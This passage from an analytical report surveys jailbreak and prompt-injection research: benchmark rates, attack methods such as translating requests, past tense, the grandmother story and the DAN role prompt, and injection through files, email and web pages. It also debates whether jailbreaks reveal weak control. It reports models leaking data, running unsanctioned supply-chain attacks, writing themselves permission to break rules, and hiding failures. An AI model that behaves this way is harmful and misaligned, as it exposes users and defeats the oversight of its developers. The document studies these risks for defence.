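| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 15.7% | 78.5% | 56.1% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o | 48.4% | 48.9% | 72.7% | 13.6% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 82.2% | 1.1% | 80.5% | 0% |

Mistral Large 2 rarely refused harmful tasks even without the jailbreak, so the jailbreak had few refusals to overcome. Claude 3.5 Sonnet usually refused, but the jailbreak template raised its harm score fivefold. Claude scored 81.9% on the harmful tasks it no longer refused and 82% on the harmless ones. The jailbreak had therefore overcome most of its refusals without making it less competent.

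Andriushchenko and colleagues suggest that the high scores without a jailbreak may mean that safety training does not fully carry over from chat to agents. The agents' standing instructions, which encouraged them to use their tools and not hand work back to the user, may also have raised the scores. When the researchers added an instruction to refuse harmful requests, GPT-4o's score without a jailbreak fell from 48.4% to 16.6%.

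These models date from 2024, and many newer ones are harder to jailbreak. But the attacker used only one general template and made one attempt per task, so the scores are roughly a lower bound on what a determined attacker could have achieved against these models.

### Why the number of attempts matters

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

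1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Chance of success per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | Over 99.9% |

A model that complies with a harmful request once in 1,000 attempts looks very safe in a test that tries each request once, but an attacker who can send 1,000 prompts still has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Software makes it easy to send that many. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* describes how AISI's red team, a group that attacks models to find their weaknesses, sent thousands of automated prompts to a chatbot that had refused to explain how to make a biological weapon, and eventually got detailed instructions.

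Jailbreaks can fail on most attempts and still succeed against every model tested. According to Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*, 1.8 million attempts on 22 models produced more than 62,000 harmful behaviours, a rate of about 3.4%, and every model was vulnerable.

But attempts are rarely independent. Suppose a tenth of the forbidden requests succeed 1% of the time and the rest never do. The average success rate is 0.1% per attempt, as in the middle row of the table, but 1,000 attempts at each request would succeed on only about 10% of them, not 63%. Repeating a prompt helps little if the model refuses the request for a stable reason.

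The *AgentHarm* results suggest that repeated attempts at the same task tend to have similar results. With the jailbreak template and some randomness in its replies, GPT-4o had an average harm score of 70.7%. Counting only the best of five attempts at each task raised the score to 83.7%. If each attempt were an independent success or failure with a 70.7% chance of success, at least one of the five would succeed 99.8% of the time. The comparison is rough because the scores include partial credit, and GPT-4o did not get full marks even on harmless tasks.

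An attacker who learns from each failure can do better than the formula predicts. A success rate from a fixed list of prompts doesn't measure this improvement, which is one reason to let skilled people attack a model and to record how long they take to succeed.

### Attacks that reach an agent through its work

People other than the user can also attack an agent. *CLAWSAFETY* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested indirect prompt injections against agents with access to realistic work files, email and the web. The user was innocent in all 120 cases. During a conversation of up to 64 turns, the agent came across hostile text in a file of working instructions, an email from a trusted sender or a web page. An attack counted as a success only if the agent fully carried out the harmful action, such as putting confidential data into an outgoing message.

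In the main agent framework, the attack success rate ranged from 40.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 75.0% for GPT-5.1. Across all the configurations tested, attacks worked 69.4% of the time through instruction files, 60.5% through email and 38.4% through web pages. Success also varied with the kind of harm. Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked data in 65% of the cases designed to make it do so, but never forwarded login credentials or took a destructive action. GPT-5.1 did each of these in at least 60% of the relevant cases.

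The researchers ran each case three times and counted the majority outcome, which can understate the risk from a persistent attacker. An attack that works in 30% of independent runs has about a 22% chance of succeeding in at least two of three runs, but a 66% chance of succeeding at least once.

The paper's subtitle is *"Safe" LLMs, Unsafe Agents*, but its main results show only that agents are vulnerable. They don't compare the agents with the same models in chat, so they don't measure how much safety a model loses when it becomes an agent. For the claim that models become less safe as agents, the paper relies partly on earlier work, including a finding that a model can refuse a request in its text while carrying it out through tool calls. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 274 papers and also concluded that a model's safety training does not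 fully transfer when it gets tools, memory and autonomy. By the survey's count, about two in five attacks on agents either carry over unchanged from the underlying model or become stronger in an agent.

Planted instructions test a different weakness from open requests for harm, so these rates are not directly comparable with those in *AgentHarm*. The rates also depend on the software around the model. Moving Claude Sonnet 4.6 to a different agent framework raised the overall success rate from 40.0% to 48.6%.

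### How much effort a jailbreak takes

AISI measures how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. In its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI reported that it had found one for every system it had tested. With these jailbreaks, the systems gave forbidden information almost as accurately as similarly capable models without safeguards.

Jailbreaking one system to get forbidden biological information took 10 minutes, while a system released six months later took more than 7 hours. An attack that was already public worked on the earlier system, but the later one required a new attack. AISI expects that a novice would take far longer.

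Xander Davies, who leads the red team, attributes this progress mainly to companies' effort and investment. Davies (2025) writes in *State of Jailbreaks* that some people had expected smarter models to resist manipulation because they would understand the situation better. But in data from a public attack competition, scores on a standard capability test accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). The trend was slightly positive but far too small to explain a fortyfold increase in the effort needed to jailbreak a model.

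Better evidence comes from comparing different attacks on the same model. One model took about 5 hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Since its general capability was the same in both cases, the difference probably came from defences the developer had built against biological misuse. Some kinds of request may also be easier to block because they have fewer legitimate uses.

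A more recent case also suggests that capability alone does not make models resistant to jailbreaks. OpenAI described GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol as its most capable released models for cybersecurity. According to thezvi, their resistance to jailbreaks got worse, and OpenAI then had to adjust when they refuse high-risk requests.

AISI continued to find universal jailbreaks in 2026:

- In February, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.
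- It took six hours to develop an attack on GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request in the test, including tasks in which the model acted as an agent, as The Decoder reported. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version.
- According to Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, an article by a security vendor, OpenAI's system card says that AISI found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing before the launch of GPT-5.6, some of them within hours. OpenAI had itself spent over 700,000 GPU hours on automated searches for such attacks.

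The six hours for GPT-5.5 and the seven hours for the earlier system do not show that defences stopped improving, because one test covered cybersecurity and the other biology, and the attackers had improved in the meantime. Davies calls time a rough measure and says his team develops more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders make progress.

Money is another measure of effort. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research non-profit FAR.AI, estimates what an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak with FAR.AI's automated toolkit, which combines known techniques. FAR.AI ran several hundred thousand prompts and counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. Grok 4.5 cost $58 to break across all the domains tested, and Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak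 for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would probably cost more than $14,000.

This seems to conflict with AISI's result for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the attackers were different. FAR.AI's headline figures are for a low-effort attacker who recombines known techniques, while AISI's experts can invent new ones. A model can be hard to break with public methods even if specialists can still break it within hours. OpenAI also says it reproduces and mitigates the jailbreaks that testers report.

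### The model and the system around it

Users rarely meet a model on its own, and a product's filters may stop a request or a reply. If a request reaches the model, then

P(harmful reply reaches the user) = P(model complies) × P(filter misses the reply, given that the model complies)

An attack's success rate against a whole system doesn't measure how easily the model itself is jailbroken, because the rate also depends on the output filter. If an attack makes the model comply 60% of the time and the filter misses 2% of the harmful replies, the attack succeeds 1.2% of the time. The rate is the same for a model that complies only 2% of the time behind a filter that misses 60% of harmful replies.

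Developers can also block a jailbreak without changing the model. CybersecAsia reports that after Amazon researchers jailbroke Claude Fable 5, Anthropic reinstated the model with an updated safety classifier, which the company says blocks that jailbreak in over 99% of cases. The new classifier makes the product safer, but if the weights stayed the same, the jailbreak would still work on the model without the classifier.

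*Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI* (Mia, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest comparison with defences on and off. It tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, in a common agent framework with nine attacks and 16 defences that work while the model is in use. The undefended model gave harmful replies to only 2.5% of plainly worded harmful requests. On a separate set of harmful requests, the nine attacks succeeded 34% of the time on average, with rates for individual attacks ranging from 0% to 76%.

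The table shows some of the defences. Self-Reminder adds an instruction to behave responsibly, and Erase-and-Check deletes different parts of the prompt and checks the resulting versions for harmful content. The last column comes from a test with harmless questions.

| Defence | Average attack success | Success of the best attack | Harmless questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 76% | 8.0% |
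| Erase-and-Check | 21.1% | 46% | 46.8% |
| Self-Reminder | 6.4% | 20% | 22.0% |
| SafeProbing | 5.1% | 18% | 6.4% |
| Paraphrasing the prompt | 0.7% | 2% | 33.2% |
| Prompt Guard, an input filter | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Prompt Guard stopped every attack by refusing everything, so an attack success rate means little without a measure of usefulness. The average across attacks can also mislead, because a sensible attacker would choose the most effective one. With SafeProbing, the most effective attack succeeded 18% of the time, more than three times the average.

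*AgentHarm* includes a similar comparison for larger models. Adding the instruction to refuse harmful requests cut the jailbroken models' harm scores from 72.7% to 9.5% for GPT-4o and from 68.7% to 29.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only from 80.5% to 79.5% for Mistral Large 2. The researchers had tuned the jailbreak template without this instruction, so an attacker who knew about the instruction might find a template that works better.

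Checking only the final reply is especially inadequate for agents, which may act before they write one. Mia and colleagues tested an attack on an agent's planning that raised the share of unsafe plans from 26.0% to 91.5%, while the rate of harmful final replies fell from 13.5% to 11.5%, a difference of about one request. When the model evaluated its own reply as a defence, none of the final replies were harmful, but 93.6% of the plans were still unsafe.

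AISI switched off the filters when it gave GPT-6 Astra simulated cybersecurity tasks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) explains that the institute wanted to measure what the model attempts with no interventions. Nobody asked the model to attack anything outside the task, so this was not a jailbreak test. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 never completed an attack on out-of-scope software suppliers, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in 29.2%.

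The 29.2% rate is closer to a measure of the model's tendency to attack in these tasks than an estimate of how often customers would see such attacks, which OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block. GPT-6 Astra may also have behaved differently if it noticed that the environment was simulated. AISI gives a similar warning in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), where it also disabled the safeguards.

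A jailbreak test of a model without filters gives little information about the filtered product, and vice versa. The effect of ChatGPT's software and instructions in OpenAI's test after the Hugging Face break-in suggests how much results for the two can differ. A developer could run the same attacks with the filters on and off, then let the attackers adapt to each version. The runs without filters would measure how far a prompt can change the model's behavior, and the runs with filters would measure how much of the resulting harm still gets past them.

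## Does jailbreakability show weak control?

A successful jailbreak shows that a hostile user can get forbidden output from a model. Some researchers draw a wider conclusion, that training also has a weak hold on the model's tendency to deceive or coerce people. The argument has four premises:

1. A jailbreak brings out conduct that the developer trained the model not to show.
2. The training therefore made this conduct rare without removing it.
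3. Developers use the same kind of training to restrain deception and aggression.
4. Agents will meet inputs that weaken this restraint even when nobody is attacking them.

If all four are true, jailbreakability is evidence of weak control over deception and aggression.

### The case from the history of jailbreaking

*Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default*, a post on the AI risk forum LessWrong, makes the argument most fully. "Alignment by default" is the view that capable models will naturally adopt human values because those values are so common in their training text. The post argues that if this view is right, a rule against helping people cause obvious and serious harm should be one of the easiest to teach. The rule is simple and common in the training text, and developers reinforce it heavily and have strong commercial reasons to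 make it work. The post considers only clear cases, such as a request for a nerve agent recipe, where no human rater would have rewarded the model for helping.

Models have nevertheless complied when users translated such requests into Zulu, put them in the past tense or placed them inside a data file. Anyone who understood the rule would know that translating a recipe doesn't make it safer. The post concludes that the models learned narrow habits that match the rule only on the training examples. It calls this inner misalignment, in which a model behaves as intended in training but has learned a different objective.

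The security researcher Nicholas Carlini, quoted in Willison (2024), similarly says that it is relatively easy to make a model look aligned, but that there are endless ways to rephrase a refused question until the model answers it. In *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that advanced AI could destroy humanity, lists jailbreaks among the signs that developers have little control. The list also includes cheating, blackmail in tests and other misconduct that no user had requested, so MIRI's case does not depend on jailbreaks alone.

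The LessWrong post gives good evidence that models learned a narrower rule than developers intended. It is less convincing about the models' objectives, because a model could refuse in English and comply in Zulu without pursuing some other goal. Wei and colleagues' account of mismatched generalisation would predict this behaviour if the model's safety training contained little Zulu.

Developers have also made progress against jailbreaks. AISI, for example, needed much longer to get forbidden biological information from a newer system. According to a footnote in the post, solving jailbreaks after years of trial and error would not show that alignment is easy. This is a fair defence of the post's claim about alignment by default, but it leaves open whether developers could gain good control through sustained work.

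### Who is in control during a jailbreak?

Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose, who argue that AI is easy to control, don't think jailbreaks show that control is weak. They write that jailbreaks "are themselves an AI control method". Developers steer a model through training and users steer it through prompts, and the model tends to follow whoever acted last. On this view, a jailbreak shows that people can steer the model easily.

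Sam Marks disagrees in a comment under Byrnes (2023), *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose*. He accepts that the attacker controlled the model, but says that the developer failed to. The developer wanted a model that would never say racist things, whatever the input, and a little pressure was enough to make it say them. Another commenter defends Pope and Belrose by pointing out that a person, not the model, has to carry out the jailbreak.

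Much of this disagreement is about what "control" means. Pope and Belrose ask whether people can direct the model at all, while Marks asks whether it stays within the limits its developer set. A car that starts without a key is easy to drive, but its owner has poor control over who drives it. The question here is whether the developer's limits hold against other people's instructions. Jailbreaks are evidence that they do not, though they are poor evidence that a model resists human direction.

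A related objection distinguishes misuse by a user, who wants the harmful result and works to get it, from misconduct by the model, which does something harmful that neither the user nor the developer asked for, like the agent that forged a return label. *Stop posting prompt injections on Twitter*, an essay from the early days of Microsoft's Bing Chat, argues that jailbreaks are misuse and should not count as misalignment. It says we don't expect kitchenware to refuse a bad user, and people don't meet this standard either, since con artists and salespeople regularly trick them into acting against their values.

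One commenter on the essay replied that it matters how much provocation a model needs before it misbehaves. We would not call a grandmother dangerous if she became violent only after someone drugged her, but we would call a person violent if mild insults were enough. This is a good reason to measure jailbreakability by how much effort a jailbreak takes. Other commenters pointed out that Bing Chat had become hostile to users who were not trying to provoke it. Jailbreak tests do not measure unprovoked hostility.

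The distinction between misuse and misconduct is harder to apply to agents. If a dishonest seller plants an instruction in an email and the buyer's agent then lies to the buyer, the seller has misused the agent, but the buyer sees an agent that lied. Pope and Belrose's reply is also weaker here, because the person steering the agent is not the person it is supposed to work for.

### Does a jailbreak reveal a leftover tendency?

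Some jailbreaks work by deceiving the model. In a well-known example, the user says their late grandmother used to sing them to sleep with a recipe for napalm, and asks to hear it again. A commenter on *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence* argues that a model that believes this story has been gullible but has made a reasonable moral judgement. If the user already knows the recipe, repeating it does little harm and may comfort them. The jailbreak then has not brought out a willingness to help with something the model regards as harmful, so the first premise is false in this case.

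According to the post, models apparently recognise that a request is harmful even while complying with it. Yong and Bach provide some support for this, since their retrained models could still recognise harmful requests. But they asked the models about the requests separately, and in one model the internal signs of perceived harm fell after it wrote an excuse for complying. A model may therefore recognise a harmful request when it sees it alone, but be less sensitive to the harm once an excuse is in the context. Encoding the request or changing its tense provides no such excuse, so gullibility is a poor explanation for those jailbreaks.

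The second premise has a different problem, which is that an attacker with enough control over the input may be able to make a model write almost anything, including things it had no particular tendency to write. According to a comment on *Eliciting bad contexts*, a post about finding inputs that make models misbehave, someone who can freely set the numbers that represent a single input token can dictate about 124 tokens of output half the time. Attacks that use ordinary text are less powerful, but the commenter says they can also dictate what a model writes.

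A jailbreak is better evidence that a harmful tendency remains after training when the prompt supplies little of the harmful behavior. If a user writes out a threat and asks an agent to repeat it, the result is almost no evidence of how aggressive the agent is. But if the user tells the agent only that its usual rules are off, and the agent then decides to threaten a supplier, finds something embarrassing in the supplier's emails and writes the threat, the agent has supplied nearly all of the aggression. Testers could report how much of the harmful content was already in the prompt, along with the success rate.

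A third reply in the comments is that a model has no single set of values, because it can play many characters. The commenter compares asking whether the whole model is aligned to asking whether the human race is left-handed. A jailbreak called DAN ("Do Anything Now") tells the model to play a character without rules. In the commenter's view, the usual assistant keeps its good values, but a different character is answering.

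Andreoletti, who defended the post, replied that what matters is whether the model as a whole is safe. He said an optimist would have to make two separate claims. The first is that developers can easily train a good character, and the second is that they can easily make it dominant even under realistic attacks. He considers jailbreaks strong evidence against the second claim but only weak evidence against the first. The commenter agreed that the good character is not reliably dominant, and added that long emotional conversations with vulnerable people can also displace it.

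This interpretation is better than saying that a jailbreak reveals the model's true character, and it can be tested. If a DAN prompt changes the character, the model should behave worse in other ways too, for instance by hiding failed steps in an unrelated task. If the prompt has only tricked the usual assistant into answering one question, its other behavior should stay about the same.

### Is refusing a user like being honest with one?

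According to the third premise, developers restrain deception with the same kind of training that produces refusals. The methods are broadly the same, but a model could learn to refuse a user's request without learning to be honest on its own initiative, or the reverse.

Jailbreaks are probably a poor measure of how well training controls deception. A refusal depends heavily on the first few words of a reply, whereas an agent can begin to deceive at any step of a long task. Refusals also vary by subject, as AISI found when it tested the same model on biological misuse and on other kinds of harm. If a model can refuse strongly on one subject and weakly on others, its weak refusals are a poor guide to whether it will report its failures when acting as an agent.

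Later training can also affect them differently. Harmless reasoning training removed most refusals in the models that Yong and Bach studied, while Plaut's agents kept most of their safety gains after they were trained to be helpful. The experiments used different models and training methods, so this comparison is only suggestive.

*Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence* would answer that refusing to help with a nerve agent is an easy rule, so a method that fails to teach it is unlikely to succeed with harder ones. But honesty should be easier to teach than refusal in one respect, because users seldom ask an agent to lie to them, whereas a model has to go against an explicit request to refuse. On the other hand, a grader can usually see whether a model refused, but often can't tell whether its report is true. The argument from an easy rule to harder ones needs some way to weigh these differences.

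Experiments on deception itself give better support for the third premise. Anti-scheming training suppressed one model's hidden goal without removing it, and Anthropic's chat-based safety training left much of the misalignment in place on some agent tests. Deception can therefore survive training in much the same way as compliance with harmful requests. These results give developers reason to worry about deception whether or not a model is easy to jailbreak.

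Jailbreaks are still useful evidence of how far safety training carries over to new languages, formats and situations, because people have tried so many of them. If training a model to refuse harmful requests often fails to carry over, a developer should not assume that training it to be honest will.

### Will ordinary work supply such inputs?

Attackers search deliberately for jailbreaks, and the inputs they find may never occur by accident in ordinary use. If an attack depends on one exact string of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10⁹⁴ such strings, and no realistic number of conversations would include the right one by chance.

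Many jailbreaks seem to depend on their exact wording. A commenter on the LessWrong post says paraphrasing a carefully tuned jailbreak makes it much less effective. Experiments by Mia and colleagues support this. Paraphrasing the prompts stopped nearly all their attacks, though some of the reduction may have come from more frequent refusals overall.

Another commenter compares jailbreaks to passwords. People don't consider a system insecure just because a password opens it, since the password is too hard to find. The same commenter objected to a claim that Wolf and colleagues had proved jailbreaks unavoidable. After rereading the paper, the person who made the claim withdrew part of the claim, conceding that the paper does not prove that a prompt can make any possible behaviour almost certain.

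The comparison with passwords works for unusual strings but not for a request in the past tense, because people write in the past tense all the time. Dubiński and colleagues triggered misconduct by mentioning a fishing trip or asking for a certain code format. An agent could easily encounter inputs like these in ordinary work.

There are also cases from deployed products. MIRI describes how xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic remarks after xAI told it not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well supported. xAI was not trying to jailbreak Grok, but some users may also have provoked it, since Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said it had been too eager to please and to be manipulated. MIRI also cites an estimate that about 76,000 AI conversations a day have severe potential to distort a user's sense of reality. It does not give the total number of conversations,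 so we can't calculate a rate, and potential for distortion is a looser category than deception.

The fourth premise is therefore plausible. But a developer who has seen an agent deceive people in ordinary work already knows that control over the agent is weak, and learns little more about its behavior in that work from a jailbreak rate. A jailbreak test is more useful for situations nobody has observed yet, but only if the attack resembles something the agent might encounter.

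Testers could start from an ordinary task and look for the smallest natural change that makes the agent misbehave. For example, they could add a note from a manager saying that the client hates bad news, and word it in 50 ways that a real manager might use. If one of the 50 versions led the agent to hide a failed step, and 100 managers each wrote such a note, there would be about an 87% chance that at least one of them would accidentally cause the agent to hide a failure. This estimate assumes that the tested versions are representative of what managers write, so it could not be based on the success rate of prompts that testers had optimised to cause misbehaviour.

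### What connects jailbreaks to unprompted misconduct

The most direct evidence for a connection comes from models that write their own excuses or permissions, such as the self-jailbreaking models that Yong and Bach studied and the OpenAI research model that wrote itself notes to disregard its constraints. These examples suggest that a model can be jailbroken without a person doing it. A language model conditions on all the text in its context, so a permissive instruction may affect it whether a user, another agent or the model itself wrote it.

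Nobody can resist every pressure, and a person who gives in under torture is not usually a bad person. But we expect a person of good character to avoid situations that might corrupt them. An AI agent that writes itself permission to break rules is moving toward such a situation.

This suggests a way to use jailbreak tests to estimate unprompted misconduct:

misconduct through self-written excuses = share of runs with an excuse × rate of misconduct in those runs

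Records of ordinary work would give the first factor, how often the model writes an excuse for misconduct. Testers could estimate the second, how often it misbehaves when an excuse is present, by placing the model's own excuses in fresh runs, much as a jailbreaker would. Suppose a model writes such an excuse in one run in 1,000 and misbehaves in 40% of the runs that contain one. That would produce 400 cases of misconduct in a million runs. Removing the excuses from otherwise identical runs would show how many of these cases the excuses had caused. Without that comparison, OpenAI's notes could be a sign of a tendency that would have led to the same conduct anyway.

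The evidence against a simple connection comes from a comparison of 11 models, in which Eshuijs and colleagues found that neither jailbreak resistance nor most other safety benchmarks reliably predicted which models would learn to exploit users. With so few models, though, a rank correlation must reach about 0.6 in either direction to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The study also measured what models learned from bad rewards, not what finished models do unprompted.

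No published study appears to have correlated jailbreak rates with unprompted misconduct across many finished models. Individual results can be chosen to argue for or against a link. Gemini 3.1 Pro was easy to jailbreak in FAR.AI's test and also deceived fairly often in *AgentDecept*. But FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was among the models that most often tried to cheat in AISI's security tests.

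A proper study would give the same models both kinds of test, with their filters switched off. It would need about 30 models to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5. Even that may be too few, because models from the same developer resemble one another. A correlation could arise because some developers put more work into every kind of safety, even if neither tendency affects the other.

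An experiment on a single model could test more directly whether vulnerability to jailbreaks and concealment of failures are connected. Researchers could give one copy extra training against jailbreaks, such as the examples of recovery from a harmful opening that Qi and colleagues used, and then compare how often it and the original model conceal failed steps. If the trained copy concealed fewer, the two tendencies would probably share a cause. Researchers could also test the reverse by training another copy to report failures honestly and then measuring whether it is harder to jailbreak.

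Until someone does such work, a jailbreak should change our view of a particular model only slightly. AISI reported in 2025 that its experts had found a universal jailbreak in every system they had tested, so the existence of one hardly distinguishes honest models from deceptive ones. Suppose we think there is a 20% chance that a certain model is prone to deception, and that experts can jailbreak every deceptive model and 98% of honest ones. Learning that they have jailbroken this model raises the chance from 20% to only 20.3%. The cost of the jailbreak could be more informative. If 60% of deceptive models and 40% of honest ones were cheap to jailbreak, learning that this one was cheap would raise the chance to about 27%. (All these figures are invented, and nobody has measured the percentages that the calculation needs.)

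The same jailbreaks can be much stronger evidence about training methods in general. If every system fails under expert attack, current training has not made any of them incapable of harmful compliance. *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence* mainly makes this kind of general claim, and its argument is weaker as a prediction of what one agent will do.

### Two agents with opposite weaknesses

Two hypothetical agents handle customer orders. One, the pliable agent, is easy to jailbreak but almost always honest when nobody is attacking it. The other, the self-serving agent, resists jailbreaks but hides its mistakes to get better ratings. Each handles a million tasks a year. The user attempts a jailbreak in 100 of each agent's tasks, and a step fails in another 20,000.

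| | Pliable agent | Self-serving agent |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak attempts that succeed | 50% | 1% |
| Failed steps that the agent conceals | 0.01% | 5% |
| Successful jailbreaks in a year | 50 | 1 |
| Concealed failures in a year | 2 | 1,000 |

A company that chose between the two agents by jailbreak rate would pick the self-serving one and get 500 times as many concealed failures as with the pliable one. But the pliable agent is not safer for every use. If a jailbreak could release information that helps someone make a weapon, 50 successful jailbreaks might be far worse than 1,000 false reports about orders.

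Among real models, GPT-5.6 Sol has something in common with the self-serving agent, although AISI's experts jailbroke it. Llama-3-8B-Instruct is closer to the pliable agent. It behaved well before Williams and colleagues trained it on flawed ratings, and the best attack on its successor, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, usually succeeded.

The next table shows what a developer could reasonably infer from each observation.

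| Observation | What it supports | What needs separate evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is easy to jailbreak | Hostile users can misuse it | It deceives users who are not attacking it |
| The agent resists jailbreaks | Misuse will take more effort | It is honest with its users |
| The agent is honest in ordinary work | It will probably be honest in similar work | It will stay honest under attack |
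| The agent deceives in ordinary work | Training has not controlled deception in that work | Users can easily jailbreak it |

Resistance to jailbreaks may be especially misleading as evidence of control. An agent could resist because it has learned the developer's rules well, because it recognises common attacks, or because it pursues an aim of its own that a user's prompt does not easily change. Such an aim would make the agent harder to misuse but also harder to correct.

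The pliable agent's honesty depends on what it reads. Suppose dishonest sellers plant instructions to send false reports, and the pliable agent follows half of them while the self-serving agent follows 1%. We could not work out these two rates from a jailbreak rate alone. Once such instructions appear in more than about 0.2% of tasks, the pliable agent sends more false reports than the self-serving one. It could therefore be the better choice for handling a company's internal records but the worse one for an inbox that anyone can write to.

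The two agents also need different remedies. A developer can protect the pliable agent by filtering its inputs, narrowing its permissions, and limiting how much text from strangers it reads. These measures would do little about the self-serving agent's false reports, because no outsider is causing them. To address those, the developer has to compare the agent's reports with its actions and change the reward that encouraged concealment.
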